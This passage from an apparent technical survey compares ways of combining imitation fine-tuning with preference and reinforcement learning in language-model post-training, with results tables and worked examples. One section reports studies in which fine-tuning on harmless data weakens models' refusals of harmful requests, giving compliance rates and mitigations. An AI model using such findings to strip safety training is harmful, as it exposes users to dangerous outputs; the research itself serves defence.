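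These splits treat a demonstration and a preference pair as equally expensive. When the researchers generated mathematics data with GPT-4o, a demonstration cost $0.0023 and a preference label $0.0011, so the best way to split a budget may differ from the best way to split a fixed number of examples. Both kinds of data taught the same skill in each test, so the splits measure how well the two stages work together, not which has more influence when their signals conflict.

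### A lower bound for sequential training

Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, prove that training in sequence can miss the best compromise however long it runs. They measure the compromise by

λ L_DPO + (1 − λ) L_imitation

where λ is the share of the weight on preferences. Their theorem covers DPO followed by equally many steps of imitation. It states that there are datasets for which, at any λ strictly between 0 and 1, the final loss stays above the minimum by at least a constant once the number of steps is large enough.

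The proof constructs one such dataset for a model with a single parameter θ. Lowering θ makes the chosen answer more likely on one prompt, and raising θ makes the demonstration more likely on another. With equal weights (λ = 0.5), the weighted loss is lowest at θ = −5. DPO pushes θ below −10, and then imitation pushes it back above 0, where the weighted loss is at least 0.26 above its minimum. The proof does the calculation only for λ = 0.5, but the example also works for other values. Raising θ always makes the demonstration a little more likely, so imitation keeps raising it past the value that minimizes the weighted loss.

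However, θ passes through −5 on its way from −10 to 0, and stopping the imitation stage there would give the best compromise, so the loss in this example comes from training too long in the last stage. The conflict also depends on the two prompts sharing one parameter, because a model with a parameter for each prompt could satisfy both. The theorem therefore shows that sequential training can fail on some data, but not that it fails on typical data.

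### Alternating between the two losses

The same paper proposes two ways to train on both signals throughout. One, *ALRIGHT*, takes a DPO step with probability λ and an imitation step otherwise. On average, its step follows the gradient of the weighted sum of the two losses, so it amounts to fixed weighting with added noise. Fernando and colleagues prove that the gap between its weighted loss and the best possible one shrinks at least as fast as log T/√T, where T is the number of steps. Their proof assumes that only the model's output layer is trained, which makes both losses convex.

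*MAXRIGHT* works on the loss that is further from its best value. It compares

λ (L_DPO − lowest L_DPO) and (1 − λ) (L_imitation − lowest L_imitation)

and takes a step on the larger. Separate training runs supply estimates of the two lowest values. Computing both losses at every step is expensive, so in the main experiments the method did so only every tenth step and relied on older values in between. With a gap of 1,000 steps, training swung back and forth between the objectives.

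On the F/S prompt, with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the ALRIGHT rule settles around 12% S, like any other fixed weighting with w = 1. The MAXRIGHT rule settles near 28% S, where each loss is about 0.10 above its minimum.

The researchers first tested the methods on Pythia-1B, with instruction answers written by GPT-4 as demonstrations and Anthropic's human comparisons as preferences. When imitation came last, the sequential models stayed biased towards it even after five 1,000-step passes of DPO and only one of imitation. When DPO came last, the sequential models did better than the alternating ones on the DPO loss and generally worse on the imitation loss. The alternating methods gave a more even spread of compromises between the two losses. They also took little extra time, whereas computing both losses at every step could lengthen training by more than half.

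### A last stage that lost on win rate

The results for Llama-3-8B at first seem to be an exception to the last-stage advantage. The sequential models trained on demonstrations first and then with DPO, for four passes in total. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each model's answers with the answers people had preferred in held-out comparisons.

| Method | Win rate, λ = 0.25 | Win rate, λ = 0.5 | Win rate, λ = 0.75 | MMLU |
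|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, then DPO | 57.2% | 65.6% | 59.4% | 72.7–73.2% |
| Weighted sum | 81.9% | 84.2% | 88.4% | 72.3–73.5% |
| ALRIGHT | 88.3% | 85.8% | 87.3% | 72.7–75.5% |
| MAXRIGHT | 86.6% | 86.1% | 83.8% | 72.4–74.2% |

For the sequential models, the three columns correspond to one, two and three of the four DPO passes. The percentages are consistent with a test of about 640 prompts, so differences of up to four points between the mixed methods could be due to chance. The gap between the mixed methods and the sequential models is far too large to be due to chance.

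If the last stage has an advantage, the models that finished with preference training should have done well on a preference test, but they did not. This is probably because the judge's preferences were closer to the demonstrations than to the human comparisons. Asked what goes in a tackle box, the sequential model answered, "Lures for fish. And stuff. Hooks. And maybe a worm." The other models gave fuller lists. The human-preferred answers are often casual and sometimes poor, while the demonstrations came from GPT-4, a model related to the judge. The DPO stage may therefore have determined the style of the final model's answers and lowered its scores as a result.

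Training times also differed. The joint methods stopped once they reached a target set by an earlier ALRIGHT run, but the sequential method had no stopping rule, so overtraining may have contributed to the difference in results. MMLU scores were nearly equal, so neither approach seems to have reduced the model's knowledge much.

### Sequential training with automatic checks

With verifiable rewards, however, imitation followed by reinforcement learning can outperform mixing the two. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) found in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* that many papers reporting gains from mixed training had compared it with faulty imitation runs. A bug in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, discarded all but the first part of each batch when the optimizer ran on the CPU. Another bug, in the OpenRLHF framework, averaged the loss incorrectly.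 Fixing both raised the average score of an imitation-trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 48.3% to 54.0%.

The model averaged 57.0% on six mathematics benchmarks after a correct imitation stage followed by 500 steps of GRPO, compared with 53.2% for the best published mixed method. A version with only 50 GRPO steps also beat the mixed methods and used less computation. On science and general-knowledge tests, the sequential model scored 59.9%, behind one mixed method at 62.5%.

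The difference was much larger on Llama-3.1-8B, at 43.7% against 21.5%. That model had little earlier training on mathematics, and without prior imitation it rarely produced a correct answer to reinforce. After imitation, it started reinforcement learning with a reward of about 60%, while the mixed methods started near zero.

The demonstrations in these experiments had correct final answers, so they rarely conflicted with the checker. The results therefore support using imitation to prepare a model for later training, but they don't show what happens when raters reject the demonstrated style. Fernando and colleagues also used OpenRLHF, but for all their methods, so the averaging bug would have affected both sides of their comparison.

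### What two theorems prove about forgetting

Niu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training*, argue that each stage necessarily harms the other. Their first theorem assumes that imitation has matched the demonstrations' distribution exactly. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty then reaches its ideal result, and the imitation loss rises by

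log(average of exp(r/β)) − (average of r)/β

with both averages taken over the demonstrations. This quantity is the KL divergence from the demonstrations' distribution to the new model, so it is never negative. The theorem is therefore close to a definition, like the earlier argument that DPO must make the chosen answers less likely.

The theorem does not determine how large the rise is. In the F/S example, the rise is 0.02 nats at β = 2, 0.07 at β = 1, 0.37 at β = 0.5 and 7.6 at β = 0.1. If all rewards lie within a range of width D, Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality, limits the rise to D²/(8β²). A large β or a narrow range of rewards can therefore make the forgetting negligible.

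For the opposite order, the second theorem states that imitation lowers the reward that reinforcement learning had reached. This follows almost directly from the proof's assumptions, which are that imitation moves the model by at least some minimum KL divergence and that the reward falls by at least a fixed multiple of that divergence. The second assumption can fail when a checker accepts both F and S, because imitation can then move probability from one to the other without lowering the reward. The proof also assumes that reinforcement learning reaches a maximum of the plain reward, but a KL penalty stops training short of that maximum. At β = 1, the F/S model stops at 25% S, and later training on demonstrations that showed only S would raise its reward.

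A weaker result in the same paper is more useful for bounding the damage. If imitation moves the model by a KL divergence of at most B, and rewards lie between −R and R, the average reward can rise or fall by at most R√(2B). For rewards between −1 and 1 and B = 0.01, the limit is about 0.14, so a short imitation stage can do only limited harm on those prompts.

Niu and colleagues tested both orders on Qwen3-0.6B with CoLA, a collection of 10,657 sentences that linguists labelled grammatical or ungrammatical. GRPO gave a reward of +1 for a correct label and −1 for a wrong one. When GRPO followed imitation, the imitation loss rose abruptly and eventually exceeded the original model's. In the reverse order, the average reward dropped sharply and ended at 0.343, below the original model's 0.385. These rewards correspond to accuracies of about 67% and 69%.

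The demonstrations and the checker used the same labels, so the rise in imitation loss can't come from a disagreement over the right answer. A plausible cause is a change in wording or format, which can make the demonstrated text less likely while the label stays correct. That is a much milder kind of forgetting than losing an ability, though results from one small model on one task give little idea of how common either kind is.

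### Imitation that goes on too long

Imitation can also damage a model in ways that a later stage only partly repairs. In *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained two models on a card game in which the player combines four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training. In a second test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13, to check whether the models had learned arithmetic or only the original game.

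| Accuracy with the changed rule | Llama-3.2-11B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Early in imitation | 17.5% | 19.7% |
| After full imitation | 9.0% | 17.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 15.4% | 19.7% |

Accuracy on the original game and fit to held-out examples of it both kept improving throughout imitation training, so a trainer who watched only those two measures would have seen no reason to stop.

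A follow-up paper, *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025), started reinforcement learning from many points along the Llama run. Reinforcement learning restored lost accuracy only when it began between imitation steps 420 and 1,200, where the model solved roughly 40% to 80% of the original games. Outside that range, the model's attempts were too often all wrong or all right, which gives reinforcement learning little to learn from. Later reinforcement learning can therefore repair moderate overtraining in the imitation stage, but not severe overtraining.

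Even successful repairs rarely beat the best early checkpoint. In a larger test on mathematics, Qwen-2.5-7B's average score on six unrelated benchmarks fell from 55.3% at its best checkpoint to 51.1% after imitation, and the repair raised it to 54.6%. The comparison slightly favours early stopping because the researchers chose the best checkpoint by its score on the same kind of test.

Other experiments with agents and reasoning models had similar results. In *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025), agents that navigate screens began reinforcement learning after one to five passes of imitation. The agent with one pass started with a lower reward but finished with the highest. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that earlier skills declined with every pass of imitation, but under reinforcement learning they dipped at first and then recovered. The model trained with reinforcement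 learning forgot less even though its KL divergence from the original was larger, so a small KL divergence doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its old skills.

The source of the demonstrations also matters. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), demonstrations from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen3 model. The paper attributes the difference to the demonstrations being closer to what the smaller Qwen3 model already tended to write.

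### Imitation that prepares for reinforcement learning

When imitation is only the first stage of training, test scores after that stage may be a poor guide to how well it prepares a model for later stages. In *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models with several variants of the imitation loss, then gave them identical reinforcement learning on logic puzzles. The ranking of the variants changed considerably, and for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the variant that scored best after imitation scored worst after reinforcement learning.

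The researchers blame demonstrations that continue in ways the model would rarely continue itself. Reinforcement learning works on the model's own attempts, so it seldom revisits those passages. Their method, *PEAR*, keeps the imitation loss but multiplies the loss on token t by

γ^(T−t) × ∏ π(token j) / π_source(token j), for j from t + 1 to T

where T is the length of the demonstration, π_source is the model that wrote it and γ is a constant just below 1. The weight is small when the rest of the demonstration is much less likely under the model in training than under its source. If the source gives the continuation a probability of 0.72 and the trained model gives it 0.02, the weight is about 0.03. In practice, the method clips these ratios so that a few tokens can't dominate.

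After GRPO on mathematics problems, average accuracy on five benchmarks was as follows.

| Starting model | Ordinary imitation first | PEAR first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math | 28% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 1.5B | 14% | 39% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 39% | 43% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 35% | 41% |

The 25-point gain is hard to interpret, because ordinary imitation left that model with only 1% on one of the competition tests. Oddly, the 8-billion-parameter model also scored below the 4-billion one after ordinary imitation, which suggests that the baseline settings may not have suited every model. The gains of four to six points on the other models are more believable.

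PEAR reduces the influence of demonstrations where they differ most from the model's usual output, which leaves less for the next stage to undo. Reinforcement learning changed the parameters less in models that started from PEAR. The rewards in that stage all came from automatic checks. With human preferences, the same weighting could discard demonstrations in an unfamiliar style that raters would have liked.

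### Later fine-tuning that weakens refusals

Many companies fine-tune a finished chat model on their own demonstrations, which makes imitation the last stage. This can weaken the model's refusals of harmful requests, a behaviour that developers usually teach with demonstrations, preferences or both.

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on harmless data to make 138 versions. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model obeyed rose by at least 10 percentage points. Most runs used 1,600 examples and LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the parameters.

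The loss of refusals depended heavily on the kind of training data. Alpaca, a set of general instructions with helpful answers, weakened refusals in all 21 LoRA runs on the seven main models. On Llama-3.1-8B, general-instruction and coding data raised compliance with harmful requests from 0.7% to 34–59%, and training all the parameters raised it to 54–84%. Compliance was 1.4% or lower when the same model was trained on school mathematics or medical questions.

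Training on mathematics isn't always safe, however. It weakened refusals in OLMo-2-13B, and *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that GSM8K did substantial damage in Llama-3.1-8B itself. Differences in training settings or tests may explain the conflict.

None of these datasets contained an instruction to obey harmful requests. But nearly every answer in general-instruction data begins by helping, and imitation may strengthen that opening for all prompts. Cao and colleagues' measurements of the models' internal states fit this account. They trained a simple classifier to tell harmful from harmless requests in the original model, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, it separated the two kinds about as well as before. At the last position before the answer, the separation fell to a median of 38% of its original size in models whose refusals had weakened,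 compared with 87% in the others. The models' internal states still distinguished harmful requests, but this had less effect on how the answers began.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found that training on 100 harmless examples could raise the rate of unsafe answers from near zero to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. They also tested whether gradient conflict was responsible, and found that the examples whose gradients conflicted most with safety training did similar damage to those that conflicted least and those chosen at random. This is consistent with Bhandari and colleagues' measurements, which showed nearly perpendicular gradients when one DPO stage eroded another.

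A few safety examples restored the lost refusals, and starting the answer with a fixed refusal-style phrase halved the rate of unsafe answers without further training. LoRA reduced the early damage but protected less as the fine-tuning data grew. Including some safety examples in the last stage therefore looks like a better safeguard than LoRA alone. InstructGPT's preference stage similarly included web text to preserve older abilities.

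## Weights that change during training

With a fixed imitation weight, a demonstration counts as much at the last step as at the first, although the model may learn a lot from it early on and nothing later. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 therefore recompute the weight during training. MAXRIGHT, in the previous section, did this by comparing the two losses. The newer methods use the model's uncertainty, its success rate, or the probability it gives to each token of a demonstration. Nearly all of them use verifiable rewards on mathematics problems, so "reward" below means the result of an automatic check unless otherwise noted.

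### A weight set by uncertainty

*Supervised reinforcement fine-tuning* (SRFT), from Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRFT*, trains on demonstrations and on the model's own attempts at every step. It multiplies the imitation loss by

w = 0.5 × exp(−H)

Here H is the *entropy* of the model's next-token probabilities. It is zero when the model is certain of the next token and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. The weight w is about 0.37 at an entropy of 0.3 and 0.11 at 1.5. The trainer treats w as a constant within each step, because otherwise the model could lower its loss by becoming less certain.

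Fu and colleagues give imitation less weight when the model is uncertain, as measured by its entropy, even though an uncertain model could have the most to learn. They chose this rule after running imitation on a model that had already been through reinforcement learning. That model had low entropy and averaged 49.4% on five mathematics benchmarks. Once imitation began, its entropy jumped, and its average ended at 37.4%. They take high entropy as a sign that demonstrations from another model are disrupting the way the model already answers. When imitation raises the entropy, the rule reduces the weight of imitation, which limits further disruption.

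A second weight, 0.1 × exp(H), where H is entropy, applies to the model's own correct attempts. The two weights are equal when H is about 0.8. Below that, the imitation loss has the larger weight.

However, entropy measures confidence, and a model can be confident in an answer that contradicts the demonstrations. If each answer in the F/S example is a single token, w is 0.36 when the model writes S 10% of the time, 0.25 at 50% and almost 0.5 at 99.98%. Imitation is therefore weakest when the model is undecided and strongest when it is nearly certain of either answer.

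On the same five benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored about 59% after SRFT, 54.5% after imitation followed by reinforcement learning, and 49.3% after reinforcement learning alone. Replacing the adaptive imitation weight w with a constant of 1.0 lowered the SRFT score by 4.0 points, which Fu and colleagues present as evidence for adaptive weighting. But w cannot exceed 0.5, so the replacement at least doubled the imitation weight. The drop may come from too much imitation, so a constant of 0.2 or 0.3 would have been a fairer comparison.

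The baselines were also weak. Limozin and colleagues found that Fu and colleagues had trained their imitation baseline with a learning rate ten times lower than other papers used. Better settings raised that baseline from 48.3% to 53.8% on a slightly different set of tests, which cut SRFT's lead over plain imitation from 7.6 points to 2.1.

### Demonstrations among the model's own attempts

LUFFY, from Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, needs no separate imitation loss. It puts one demonstration into a GRPO group with seven of the model's own attempts, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. If the demonstration is correct and k of the seven attempts are too, the demonstration's advantage is

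1 − (k + 1)/8 = (7 − k)/8

The model imitates more strongly on prompts where it succeeds less often. The advantage is 0.875 when all seven attempts fail, 0.5 when three succeed and zero when all succeed.

The method matters most when every attempt fails. Ordinary GRPO learns nothing from such a prompt because all the rewards are equal. If the group includes a demonstration, it gets an advantage of +0.875 and each failed attempt gets −0.125. Training then makes the demonstration more likely and the failed attempts less likely, because there is now a success to compare them with.

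Yan and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.1-8B on a set of hard problems. Under ordinary reinforcement learning the training reward collapsed to zero, while under LUFFY it rose steadily. But when Limozin and colleagues used LUFFY to train the same model on the mathematics dataset that Yan and colleagues had released, the reward stayed largely flat over 500 steps.

Another way to help a failing model is to give it the beginning of a correct solution as a hint and have it write the rest, as in *unified fine-tuning* (UFT), from Mingyang Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2025). The model learns to imitate the hint, and the reward applies to the continuation. The average share of the solution given in the hint falls smoothly to zero during training, so the step number determines which signal has more influence, whether or not the model is ready.

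Mingyang Liu and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning without hints can need at least B^H/4 attempts to reach a 50% success rate when a solution has H steps with B options at each. With ten steps and ten options, that is 2.5 billion attempts. With hints, the number can grow as slowly as BH⁵ log B. In practice, though, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained with hints but without the imitation term did worse than one trained by imitation alone, probably because a reward carries little information about how to solve the problem. Adding the term made small models perform as well as those trained by imitation and then reinforcement learning.

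### From one global weight to one per token

CHORD, from Wenhao Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, starts from the weighted sum

(1 − μ) L_GRPO + μ L_imitation

In its first version, μ falls from 0.9 to 0.05 over the first 200 steps of mathematics training and then stays constant, so the imitation weight w in the earlier notation falls from 9 to about 0.05. As in UFT, the step number determines the weight. Two-stage training is the extreme case, in which μ drops from 1 to 0 in a single step.

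The starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote solutions that averaged 659 tokens, while the demonstrations, which came from DeepSeek-R1, averaged 6,132. After training with a falling weight on the demonstrations, the model's solutions averaged 6,081 tokens. The demonstrations had therefore determined the length of its answers, even though their weight was small for most of the run.

The second version keeps μ at 0.1 and multiplies the imitation loss on each token by p(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives that token. The factor is largest at p = 0.5 and nearly removes the loss when p is close to 0 or 1. The model has little left to learn from tokens with p close to 1, and training on tokens with p close to 0 might disrupt its own way of reasoning.

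| Training | AMC (mathematics) | MMLU-Pro (general) | Tool use | Tokens per mathematics answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 52.1% | 45.8% | 77.1% | 1,423 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 58.4% | 51.3% | 76.1% | 4,830 |
| CHORD, falling weight | 60.8% | 43.3% | 77.6% | 6,081 |
| CHORD, weight per token | 62.5% | 56.2% | 78.5% | 2,444 |

The tool-use column is for a different model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. With per-token weights, the mathematics model gained more accuracy from the demonstrations and copied much less of their length.

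LUFFY also weights tokens, but its revised version favours less likely ones. The basic version multiplies each token's gradient by p, the probability the model gives that token. Yan and colleagues found that the model then learned mostly from tokens it already gave a high probability, so they changed the factor to 0.1p/(p + 0.1)². The table compares both factors with ordinary imitation's weight of 1. LUFFY also multiplies each gradient by the demonstration's advantage.

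| Probability of the token | Ordinary imitation | LUFFY, basic | LUFFY, final | CHORD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The starting models may explain why the two papers disagree about unlikely tokens. LUFFY's main experiments used a base model, which had no settled way of answering to disrupt, while CHORD's used chat models. Wenhao Zhang and colleagues also tried a weight that increases as p falls, and accuracy on AMC dropped to 34.4%, compared with 55.0% for reinforcement learning alone in the same setting. In the tool-use test, they replaced DeepSeek-R1's demonstrations with those of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a weaker model whose style was closer to the trained model's. This raised the score of imitation followed by reinforcement learning from 76.1% to 77.7%.

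Per-token weighting can decide the F/S conflict. With only two answers, p(1 − p) is the same for both, so it multiplies the whole slope of the imitation loss. The same factor appears in the slope of reinforcement learning with a perfect reward model, and the two cancel where the losses balance:

w (σ(z) − 0.1) = ln 3 − β (z + ln 9)

At β = 0.1 and w = 1, the model settles at 82% S, compared with 30% under ordinary imitation. A rule meant to stabilise training also moved most of the influence from the demonstrators to the raters.

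### Combining group rewards with token weights

*GFT* (Gan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) introduces group fine-tuning, which uses both ideas. Each group contains one demonstration, three solutions from a larger teacher model and four attempts by the model being trained. The update has two factors.

1. Each answer gets a GRPO-style advantage within its group.
2. For each token, the trainer multiplies the ordinary imitation gradient by the advantage, and also by p if p is below a threshold τ.

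The advantage determines whether the model moves towards an answer or away from it, and the token's probability determines how far. A threshold of about 0.7 worked best. Lower thresholds made training unstable, and higher ones made the model learn too slowly. The scores below are for MATH, a set of competition-style problems.

| Starting model | Imitation | GRPO | GFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 60.7% | 66.0% | 70.5% |
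| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 67.2% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 43.7% | 46.2% | 49.6% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct | 46.5% | 43.4% | 44.8% |

GFT and GRPO used 10,000 training questions with eight answers each, while imitation used 100,000 examples with one answer each. On the smallest Qwen model, removing the group advantages lowered the score to 63.9% and removing the token factor lowered it to 66.0%, so both contributed.

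Gan and colleagues also varied how many of the eight answers came from outside the model. Two outside answers and six of the model's own gave the best average on three tests, at 45.6%. Using eight outside answers gave 24.8%, and using none gave 30.8%. The score with eight is probably so low because correct solutions all earn the same reward, so in this method the model learns nothing from them unless the group also includes failures.

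### A trade-off in vision-language models

Changing the balance during training doesn't always help. In *The Synergy Dilemma of Long-CoT SFT and RL*, Jierun Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which reads images and text, on 34,000 questions with long worked solutions. They rewarded the model mostly for correct answers and averaged its scores over five benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy |
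|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.3% |
| Imitation | 51.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 55.1% |
| Two stages, imitation first | 51.4% |
| Interleaved | 53.6% |
| Progressive | 54.9% |

When the researchers applied the imitation loss to every question in the interleaved run, it dominated training. Answers grew much longer, and rewards rose more slowly or fell. They therefore limited imitation to questions the model failed on every attempt, so which loss applied depended on the success rate. The progressive version gave the model hints on those questions and shortened the hints over time, much as UFT does. Merging the two finished models, or training on a mixture of their answers, also scored below reinforcement learning alone.

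Imitation improved accuracy on the hardest questions but reduced it on the easiest, where long reasoning was unnecessary. Reinforcement learning helped at every level of difficulty, though less on the hardest questions. On MathVision, the hardest benchmark, the progressive model scored 29.8%, compared with 29.7% for imitation and 29.0% for reinforcement learning, but it lost accuracy on two other benchmarks. The models differed more in style than in accuracy, with the imitation model writing "wait" 249,091 times across its MathVision answers and the reinforcement-learning model never using the word.

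These results weaken the case that a schedule can combine the strengths of both signals. Schedules may still be useful, since both gradual versions did better than two separate stages, and the progressive one almost matched reinforcement learning. Imitation alone raised the average by only 1.1 points, so the weak demonstrations may have limited what it could add. By contrast, *OpenVLThinker* reports that another vision-language model improved significantly when its developers alternated imitation and reinforcement learning.

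### Adaptive weights and a well-tuned constant

On a single conflict, a constant weight may be able to reach any outcome that a changing weight can. With SRFT's entropy rule for the imitation weight and reinforcement learning at β = 0.1, the F/S model settles at about 70% S, where w is 0.27, and a constant weight of 0.27 settles at the same point. Any advantage of such a rule must come from training's path or from where it stops. But LUFFY and the per-token version of CHORD give different weights to different prompts or tokens, which one constant can't copy.

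The most direct test is in the CHORD paper, where Wenhao Zhang and colleagues compared the falling weight with constant values of μ, including 0.02, 0.1 and 0.5. Every constant gave a lower reward, and the smallest constant did about as well as reinforcement learning alone. But the search was coarse and compared rewards during training rather than test scores. The paper's best method overall also kept μ constant and varied only the token weights.

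The same researchers tried setting μ to a threshold minus the average reward, so that imitation faded as the model improved. This meant tuning the threshold instead of μ. On tool use, a threshold of 0.5 scored 78.1%, while 0.7 scored 75.6%, below the 77.1% of reinforcement learning alone.

LUFFY averaged 50.1% on six mathematics benchmarks after 616 GPU hours, compared with 40.1% after 1,064 hours for reinforcement learning with an added imitation loss. The main results include only one run with the added loss, so they can't show how well a tuned weight would do. In Yao and colleagues' phone-app experiments, varying the weight made almost no difference.

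Yan and colleagues also ran LUFFY for 1,040 GPU hours, the same as their two-stage baseline, and LUFFY scored 50.4% to the baseline's 48.2%. But that baseline had the software faults that Limozin and colleagues later found. With the faults fixed, imitation alone scored 52.2% on the same benchmarks, higher than LUFFY. The corrected two-stage recipe beat every mixed method that Limozin and colleagues compared, but they did not test a tuned constant weight either.

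The claim that adaptive weights beat a well-tuned constant at equal compute is still unproven. A fair test would give both methods the same number of GPU hours, including those spent on tuning. It would try constants at fairly close intervals, including the average weight that the adaptive method used.

### What would carry over to human preferences

None of the five main methods was tested on human preferences in its paper, and Gan and colleagues list subjective rewards as an open problem. The closest test is a CHORD experiment in which a language model judged answers to medical questions. CHORD scored 80.6 with the falling weight and 81.3 with the per-token weight, against 76.8 for reinforcement learning alone. But the CHORD models' answers were 1,128 to 1,395 tokens long, against 685 for reinforcement learning alone, and the judge may have favoured longer answers. The best evidence on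 human preferences still comes from Fernando and colleagues, whose MAXRIGHT had no consistent advantage over a weighted sum.

Rules based on entropy, token probability or the step number need no reward, so a trainer could use them unchanged with preference signals. A threshold on the average reward would be harder to transfer, because adding 10 to every score would leave a reward model equally good but switch imitation off. Group advantages don't have this problem, because subtracting the average removes any constant added to the scores. A reward model gives graded scores, so the rewards in a group would rarely all be equal, and the case that most favours LUFFY would seldom arise.

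When a checker assigns the reward, nearly every demonstration in these experiments earns the full amount. Raters may prefer the model's own answer, and LUFFY would then train the model away from the demonstration. Suppose the demonstration and six of the model's seven attempts are F, with a reward of 0, and the other attempt is S, with a reward of 1.10. The average is 0.14, so S gets an advantage of +0.96 and every F, including the demonstration, gets −0.14. An imitation loss would have pushed the model towards F regardless of what the raters preferred. LUFFY scores the demonstration in the same way as the model's attempts, so the raters' preference decides the outcome when the two signals disagree.

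## Inferring one reward from demonstrations and preferences together

A trainer can assume that the people who write demonstrations and the people who compare answers are all acting, imperfectly, on the same hidden reward. The trainer infers that reward from all of their choices and trains the model to maximise it, instead of giving each kind of data its own loss and deciding how much each should count. Which signal wins depends on how reliable the trainer takes each kind of choice to be.

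### The rationality parameter

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat both kinds of data as choices from a set of options. A rater chooses between the two answers on the screen, while a demonstrator chooses among all the answers they could have written. In either case, the probability of choosing option y is

P(y) = exp(κ r(y)) / Σ exp(κ r(y′))

where the sum runs over all the options. The *rationality parameter* κ states how reliably people act on the reward. (Papers usually write it as β, but β already stands for the tie to the reference model.) For comparisons, κ = 1 gives the Bradley-Terry model, in which an option that leads by one unit of reward wins 73% of the time. At κ = 0 it wins 50% of the time, and at κ = 5 it wins 99.3%.

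Demonstrations and comparisons can have separate values, κ_D and κ_C. If the choices are independent once the reward is fixed, Bayes' rule gives

belief in r ∝ prior belief in r × Π P(demonstration | r, κ_D) × Π P(comparison | r, κ_C)

The product of the likelihoods is the same in any order, so the data source used last has no advantage, unlike in staged training. The product's negative logarithm is an imitation loss plus a preference loss, so this method also adds losses. But here both losses depend on the same reward, and their relative weight expresses a belief about the people who gave the demonstrations and preferences.

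As κ grows without limit, every choice becomes a hard constraint that the chosen option is at least as good as the alternatives. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses this limit to handle demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops in the same way. The limit is of little use for F and S, because people sometimes chose F and sometimes S, so only a tie satisfies every constraint.

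### Formal or short, as a question of evidence

Suppose the trainer at first considers it equally likely that F is better than S by one unit of reward and that S is better than F by one unit. A demonstration of F has probability σ(κ_D) under the first hypothesis and σ(−κ_D) under the second. The logarithm of their ratio is κ_D, so each demonstration of F adds κ_D to the log-odds that F is better, and each demonstration of S subtracts κ_D. Each vote for F or S shifts the log-odds in the same way, but by κ_C.

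With 100 demonstrations, 90 show F and 10 show S, a net 80 for F. With 100 comparisons, 75 favour S and 25 favour F, a net 50 for S. Therefore

log-odds that S is better = 50 κ_C − 80 κ_D

and S wins only if the trainer takes comparisons to be more than 1.6 times as reliable as demonstrations.

| κ_D | κ_C | Log-odds for S | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −30 | about 10 trillion to 1 for F |
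| 1 | 1.6 | 0 | even |
| 1 | 2 | +20 | about 490 million to 1 for S |

Doubling one assumed number turns near-certainty about F into near-certainty about S. Both conclusions are overconfident because the calculation treats the choices as independent. If a style guide told all the demonstrators to write formally, their 90 formal answers provide little more evidence than a single answer would.

The amount of data matters too. With 200 comparisons instead of 100, the net count for S is 100, and S wins even at equal reliability. By contrast, only the proportion of votes mattered in the ideal result of preference training with a reference model.

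Learning the reliabilities from the data isn't necessarily safer than fixing them in advance. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) notes that some methods fix the rationality parameter and others estimate it together with the reward. In the F/S example, the best joint estimate sets κ_C to zero, which treats the raters' choices as random, and F wins. This happens because demonstrators agree with one another more than raters do, so ignoring the raters worsens the fit less than ignoring the demonstrators would. But agreement within a group doesn't show that the group is right about what users want.

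### Atari games

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) combined the two kinds of data to train agents to play nine video games without seeing the score. Each agent first imitated an expert, then learned from a reward model fitted to comparisons of 1.7-second clips. In most runs, a program with access to the score made the comparisons, up to 6,800 per game.

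About 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which require a lot of exploration, agents made no progress from comparisons alone.

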